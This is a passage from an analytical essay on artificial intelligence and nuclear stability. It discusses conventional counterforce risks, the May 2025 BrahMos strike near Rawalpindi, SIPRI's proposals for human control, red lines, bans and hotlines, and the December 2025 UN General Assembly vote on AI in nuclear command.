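AI could also cause escalation by making nuclear forces seem vulnerable to conventional attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect greater autonomy to make conventional weapons better at counterforce, which includes finding mobile launchers and submarines, guiding missiles to them and destroying the command posts that would order retaliation. In a crisis, a state that believed its rival could disarm it this way might disperse its nuclear forces and raise their alert level or, in the worst case, fire first while it still could. The rival could mistake the dispersal for preparations to attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that a state confident in its AI might be more willing to attack a rival's nuclear forces. These risks depend on what leaders believe the technology can do, so they could arise even if the AI worked badly.

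Citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, the authors concede that key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states will probably remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker still has to destroy many hardened and dispersed targets. If so, Russia and the United States have little reason to fire first out of fear for their arsenals.

Smaller forces are more exposed, and the authors name those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten mobile launchers left only about a 10 per cent chance that any would survive. With a hundred launchers, and still assuming independent outcomes, that chance would be 63 per cent.

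Larger powers may respond by building more weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. In the United States, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines, according to Su and colleagues. The incentive to build more weapons is destabilizing in itself under the October report's broad definition of strategic stability, but under the June paper's narrow definition, a larger force that is sure to survive could even improve stability by making a first strike less likely.

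Russia provides the closest test of these ideas. Under its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, aerospace attacks by drones, as well as by aircraft and missiles, could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this with Ukrainian drone incursions, and report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. The attacks on bomber bases that they cite took place in March and June 2025, so they can't have caused the revision, but the revised doctrine seems to cover attacks of that kind.

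The June attack damaged some of Russia's strategic bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the outcome fits the argument that large, varied arsenals are hard to threaten. AI's contribution to the attack is also unclear. Su and colleagues cite a report that Ukraine trained AI for the operation at an aviation museum, but smuggling the drones close to their targets probably mattered more.

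### The BrahMos strike near Rawalpindi

India and Pakistan have much smaller arsenals and share a border. In May 2025, after militants killed 26 people in Pahalgam, the two countries fought for four days. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues write that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. They also cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the missile coming towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead.

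The adviser was Rana Sanaullah, who made the remark to a Pakistani news channel, according to Lokmat Times' *'Pak military had less than a minute to react'* (2025). The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) took it from a video on X. Neither article cites any military record to support it. Sanaullah also had a political reason to stress the danger, since he was arguing that Donald Trump had saved the world from disaster by mediating a ceasefire. India denies that Trump mediated it. More generally, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Pakistan's leaders are tempted to manipulate the nuclear threat because nuclear weapons could offset India's greater size and wealth.

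The number is plausible nonetheless. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* (2026) treats it as a reported perception, not a verified fact. The essay estimates that a BrahMos takes two to five minutes to reach Pakistani territory, and that detecting and identifying the missile takes 60 to 90 seconds. That leaves between half a minute and four minutes before the missile arrives.

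The claim about AI has a weaker basis. Su and colleagues cite *Crisis by Confusion* (2025), an article written for CISS, a Pakistani think tank, by Zahir Kazmi. He is a retired brigadier who advises the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kazmi mentions "AI-enhanced guidance" in his conclusion, but in the passage on AI he says only that upgrades such as automated target recognition were "reportedly being explored", and gives no evidence that the missiles India fired in May had them. The strike is therefore a good example of how little warning a fast missile allows, but not yet of how AI affects a nuclear crisis.

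Pakistan's main problem was that radar couldn't show whether the BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead, and faster software wouldn't have solved that either. India classes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but Kazmi argues that it could carry a compact nuclear warhead and that India's nuclear command controls some of the aircraft that launch it. This is another example of entanglement. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response. They may be right, but AI could only have identified the missile sooner and guessed at the warhead from India's past behaviour. That guess would be a prediction about intentions, the kind that Chernavskikh and Palayer trust least.

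It is also doubtful that much depended on those seconds. One missile could not have destroyed all of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads, so Pakistan's leaders could wait to see what the missile did, unless they feared losing the ability to give orders. Pakistan had waited before, in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos that crashed in Pakistani territory. In May 2025, Pakistan responded with conventional missiles, and a ceasefire followed on 10 May.

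Akhtar (2026) argues in *Stability Under Pressure* that deterrence did not collapse in the crisis. In Akhtar's view, India is testing the lower levels of escalation, assuming that Pakistan will absorb the punishment. If that is right, the greater danger is a later crisis in which India strikes closer to Pakistan's nuclear forces and Pakistan's leaders decide it is too risky to wait.

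## March to October 2025: proposals for rules on AI in nuclear forces

Two of the four SIPRI papers are about what governments could agree to do about these dangers. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (March 2025), Su, Chernavskikh and Wan surveyed existing promises and found no agreement that dealt only with AI in nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues proposed more specific measures in the October report. Both papers start from the one promise that several nuclear-armed states have made, to keep humans in control.

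### The pledge of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the pledge in July 2022, in a working paper for the NPT's review conference. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The United States put the same language in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before opening the declaration for other states to endorse that November.

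The two SIPRI papers explain the deletion differently. In March, Su and colleagues quoted an American official, who said that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". In October they wrote that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle in closed meetings, worried that a promise to leave nuclear decisions to humans might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The two explanations are compatible, since most American allies have no nuclear weapons, but outsiders can't check what officials said in private.

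The worry is reasonable, because promising that a person will order any nuclear strike does not, by itself, commit a state to refrain from strikes. But letting machines launch the weapons would not make a human decision to use them any less legitimate. The objection therefore applies mainly to a pledge made on its own, and states can answer it by committing to disarmament in the same text.

The same sentence appeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action of the second REAIM summit, part of a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. (The March paper's main text wrongly dates the summit to November, but its footnotes give the correct date.) More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in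 Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore made the pledge in some form: China, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these statements is legally binding. India, Israel, North Korea and Russia have no clear official position, according to the October report.

The same report says that the five NPT nuclear weapon states, which include Russia, have broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm. This seems to overstate Russia's acceptance. Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss a joint pledge with the other four. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the technology had not been fully studied. His statement was about the technology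 at the time and does not commit Russia to keeping human control when the technology improves.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The pledges also differ in what they cover. Suppose software classifies a signal as an attack, estimates where the missiles will land and drafts three possible responses, and a president picks one four minutes later. This would satisfy the wording that Biden and Xi used, because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording also covers the actions that inform a decision, so it could require people to take part in the earlier steps. That depends on which actions are "critical" and how much a person has to do in each. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully specified this.

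Automation bias would remain a problem even with a clear rule. The authors cite experts who call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and a governance framework accompany them.

Diplomats have discussed human control in more detail for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. Since 2014 they have held talks at the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. A 2024 UN report on these talks lists what human operators should be able to do, including limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack, and changing or interrupting the mission. Some of this is hard to apply to nuclear weapons because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so humans have to exercise control over the decision before then.

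The nuclear-armed states don't agree on rules for conventional weapons either. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement, while the United Kingdom says the right degree depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous conventional weapons.

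The October report suggests looking at how each state makes nuclear decisions, and some states have published a good deal about their process. In the United States, military commands propose and vet targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. In India, only a political council can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and an executive council advises it. Much of this work happens long before a crisis. Software that helped choose targets in peacetime would affect the options a president had years later, and a pledge about the decision to launch wouldn't cover its use.

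States have probably settled on keeping a human in the loop because they have to change little to do so. The principle addresses the risk of nuclear war by mistake without affecting their weapons or strategy, as the March paper points out. Its authors expect that any rules nuclear-armed states accept in the near future will have to be of this kind.

### Two tiers of rules

In March, Su and colleagues proposed building on the pledge in two tiers: a general commitment by all nine nuclear-armed states to human control, and red lines for particular systems. Nuclear-armed states would tell each other where advanced AI worried them most, and then agree not to use it in certain command or delivery systems. National rules could cover conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as missile defences and underwater sensors.

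The authors took the idea from the talks on autonomous weapons, where a two-tier approach has gained support. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, also reports this support. The March paper's proposal resembles that approach only loosely. In the talks, the first tier bans some weapons and the second regulates the rest, whereas the March paper starts with a principle and leaves the prohibitions until later.

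This approach is attractive mainly because it avoids having to define "military AI". In 2024 the Chinese military built a tool for intelligence analysis by adapting a publicly available Meta language model, so a rule about models designed for military use would not have covered the model until it was adapted. A rule based on a model's size would become outdated as smaller models improved. A red line for a particular system, such as the one that transmits launch orders, would last longer. But early-warning systems have used rule-based AI for decades, so negotiators would still have to say which software a red line allowed.

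States may also not want red lines. Those that think they are behind militarily may accept the risks of AI to gain an advantage. Even the preliminary exchange of concerns could be awkward, because a state that says which of its rival's systems worry it most also reveals where it feels vulnerable.

It is also unclear where states would negotiate. NPT meetings do not include India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and the five recognized nuclear weapon states may fear that limits agreed there would disadvantage them against those four. No NPT review conference had reached consensus since 2010. At the United Nations, some states without nuclear weapons see talk of "risk reduction" as a way to make having these weapons seem normal.

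In March, Su and colleagues wrote that a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October, they thought creating one was unrealistic, given poor relations between the nuclear-armed states and their unequal technology. They preferred to use the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal initiative launched by the United States. Officials from more than 40 states take part, including some from nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The initiative is unlikely to reach a consensus, but it lets officials talk frankly about how a crisis might escalate.

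Verifying compliance is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but adding AI to a missile or a command post may not change how it looks. Establishing how much the software influenced a decision is even harder. The March paper concludes that the access inspectors would need is "practically impossible" for nuclear systems, even between states that cooperate. If a state let inspectors examine its code, it could still install a different version after they left.

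The authors see a possible model in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states study how to verify disarmament when they can't share all their information. This may help build trust, but methods for checking warheads, which are physical objects, won't necessarily work for software. The authors therefore recommend starting with voluntary confidence-building measures and turning them into formal agreements later.

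### The October proposals

The October report proposes an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its system conventional. The report says that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation yet, and it gives the ban as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal".

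The ban looks difficult to achieve. Earlier in the same chapter, the authors assume that blanket prohibitions on capabilities are unlikely because states want the advantages these capabilities bring. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, or argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. Extending the ban to dual-capable platforms would make it harder to avoid but less acceptable, since it could prohibit autonomous aircraft that a state wanted only for conventional war.

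Whether anyone could verify the ban depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means that a machine may decide to launch, inspectors would have to examine the software, which they can't easily do. If it means that a nuclear weapon travels without a crew, the ban would cover every ballistic missile. A narrower ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed bombers and underwater drones would be easier to verify, at least for aircraft, because a bomber without a cockpit is hard to disguise. Inspectors would still have to find out whether a dual-capable drone was carrying a nuclear warhead.

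The United States might accept a ban on autonomous launch, which fits its own policy. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. But the US record in talks on conventional autonomous weapons is less encouraging. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a round in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA, under the same headline, adds that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers had weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures would be binding. Yet rules had wide support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

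Su and colleagues also propose rules on how armed forces use AI, modelled on two agreements between the Soviet Union and the United States. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered, among other things, harmful interference with command networks. Neither side had to give up a weapon or open it to inspection, and a ship's crew could see if the other side's ship came too close.

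This makes rules of conduct much easier to verify than a ban, provided the conduct is visible. Most of the report's examples involve conduct that is hard to see. One is the Australian, British and American sonar project, where China can't observe an algorithm analysing sonar data on an American aircraft. Another is a Chinese satellite with AI processors that photographed an American naval base. (The report dates the photograph to May 2024, but the article it cites is from April 2022.) Rules could more usefully cover how closely an uncrewed vessel may approach a crewed one.

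Such rules might also be acceptable, because China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea. The authors suggest building on that code. Submarines, however, would be hard to include, because a navy can't complain that a drone came too close to its submarine without revealing where the submarine was.

Testing standards would be the easiest measure for states to accept, because each has its own reasons to want nuclear systems that work. The authors expect most of this work to happen within states, where regulators would set stricter requirements for AI that might enter nuclear systems. Allies could then agree on common methods, including *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

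Testing for the reliability that nuclear warning needs would be difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a model raises a false alarm in fewer than one check in a million, testers need about three million independent checks with no false alarms. At one check a minute, that takes nearly six years. Testing on simulated data would be much quicker, but only as good as the simulation. Rivals also couldn't verify the results unless they saw classified data. Testing could therefore make each state's system safer without doing much to reassure its rivals.

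The report also suggests a shutdown mechanism, citing a commitment that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This could be a useful safeguard for a weapon, but switching off the AI in an early-warning system during a crisis could leave leaders with less information, unless the older system was still running alongside it.

Hotlines need no verification and cost little. Moscow and Washington set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. The authors propose similar links for incidents involving AI, and think one could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. An Indian BrahMos missile reaches Pakistan in a few minutes, so a call might not get through before the missile landed. India could still call afterwards to explain that the launch was an error, which could help if Pakistan believed it and had not yet decided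 how to respond.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

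The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states, and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all nuclear weapon states either abstained or voted against. China did not vote against, so it must have abstained. India and Pakistan also abstained if RSIS means all nine nuclear-armed states.

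| State | Pledge of human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Abstained |
| France | Working paper, 2022; REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Against |
| United Kingdom | Working paper, 2022; REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Against |
| United States | Working paper, 2022; REAIM blueprint and Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Against |
| Pakistan | REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Apparently abstained |
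| India | None | Apparently abstained |
| Israel | None | Against |
| North Korea | None | Against |
| Russia | None | Against |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States thus voted against a principle that all three had already endorsed. Differences in wording may partly explain this. Their pledge covers actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, which leaves them to judge what is critical, while the resolution covers NC3 systems as a whole. The resolution also asks states to publish their policies and voluntarily report on how they carry them out.

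The resolution's disarmament language probably also made the text harder for nuclear-armed states to support. It calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and says that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. This answers the objection that a pledge of human control legitimizes nuclear use. United Nations records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the original sponsors, all of them parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

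The United States may have had a further reason to object. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI in the committee votes on 6 November. It said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. It had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. France and the United Kingdom did not vote against the broader resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear one.

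The resolution shares several ideas with the SIPRI papers, including national declarations and confidence-building measures, but there is no evidence that the papers influenced it. It doesn't cite them, and the draft is dated 16 October 2025, the same month as the second paper. It also leaves out most of the specific measures in the October proposals, including a ban on particular weapons, rules of conduct and a hotline. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it doesn't bind states.

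The general commitment, the March paper's first tier, has therefore advanced mostly among states without nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide was visible again at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers did not attend. When the conference ended on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).
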